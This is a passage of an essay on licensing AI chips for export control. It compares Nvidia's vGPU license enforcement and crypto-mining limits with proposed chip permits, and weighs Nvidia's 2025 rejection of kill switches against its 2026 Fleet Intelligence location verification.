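Nvidia's customers mostly want to comply. A company that buys vGPU software also wants updates and technical support, and it has signed a contract that allows audits. If it cheats, it saves the license fees but may have to pay them later with interest. A smuggler has no such contract and could lose the use of the chips altogether.

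Such people exist. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The success of vGPU licensing among ordinary businesses is little evidence of how a licensing system would hold up against these buyers.

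People can bypass Nvidia's enforcement, as they can with most software limits on machines they control. A limit in firmware is more secure, and one in the chip's circuits is more secure still. Petrie worries most about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Attacks that require delicate physical work on each chip would be much harder for most owners. O'Gara and colleagues write that the protection may even have to withstand attacks by governments. Petrie also recommends that researchers independent of chipmakers test the design, since a chipmaker has reasons to keep it cheap and avoid disrupting its customers.

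Nvidia's system also appears not to cover ordinary computation on whole GPUs, the use that matters most to AI regulators. Nvidia's experience with enforcement therefore comes from virtual machines and doesn't show how well licensing would work on the largest training clusters, where thousands of chips have to keep running together.

Like vGPU licensing, even a perfect chip license would control the machine but not who uses it. Mollman reports that US lawmakers worry about Chinese companies gaining access to restricted chips remotely. Those chips would be in permitted locations, and their owners would hold valid permits. A regulator would have to make checks on tenants a condition of renewal, and then verify that owners carried them out.

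### Nvidia's position on kill switches

Nvidia opposes building such controls into its chips. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over its H20 AI chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator said that American experts had found location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post that August (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

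In NVIDIA's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." His main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. He gives the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip designed to give the government access to protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence reduced users' trust in the technology.

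Reber also rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe function. He writes that remote wipe is optional software under the user's control, while a kill switch in a chip is "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compares such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia already sells something similar. If a company runs an H100 with vGPU for Compute and a Cloud License Service (CLS) instance, Nvidia operates the server that renews the license, and without renewal the GPU eventually slows down. The customer can't turn this enforcement off in the settings. Reber's car dealer analogy fits this arrangement fairly well, although Nvidia's customer has agreed to it.

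Nvidia's vGPU licensing shows that the company can operate license-dependent throttling and that businesses will accept it for a product they want, but it doesn't show that a compulsory version would be safe. vGPU customers choose the software and sign a contract for it. They can run the license server on their own premises, or stop using vGPUs and still use the whole GPU. A control built into every chip would remove those choices and bind later owners who never agreed to it. A mistake in it could also affect far more machines.

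Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining are a better precedent for the compulsory part of chip licensing, because Nvidia built them into the cards. But they didn't depend on a permit that someone could refuse to renew. AI chip licensing is controversial because it would be compulsory and would depend on such a permit, and neither the mining limits nor virtual GPU licensing combines those two features.

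Reber's security argument applies only in part to chip licenses. Petrie's design has no backdoor and no shutdown command for a hacker to send. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licenses, which would defeat the scheme but wouldn't stop anyone's chips. To stop chips through the licensing system, an attacker would have to keep the regulator from issuing new licenses until the existing ones expired. Long-lasting licenses give some protection against this, as they do against ordinary outages. The firmware could still contain a flaw that let an attacker stop chips directly, and Reber's warning applies more strongly to that risk.

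Chipmakers may also have commercial reasons for wanting more control over their products. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs to train AI models, in breach of its terms of service. A hardware control could let Nvidia enforce those terms and sell more of its expensive data center chips. That commercial interest would strengthen the case for keeping licensing decisions away from the chipmaker.

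Nvidia has since moved toward more oversight. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use this tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export control agency. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as one leading training run uses.

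The requirement weakens the distinction Reber made in 2025. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but it will no longer be optional for these providers. Nvidia describes it as a way to verify where chips are, not to disable them, so the announcement doesn't contradict the company's position on kill switches. But it suggests that Nvidia will accept compulsory monitoring more readily than a compulsory license to compute.
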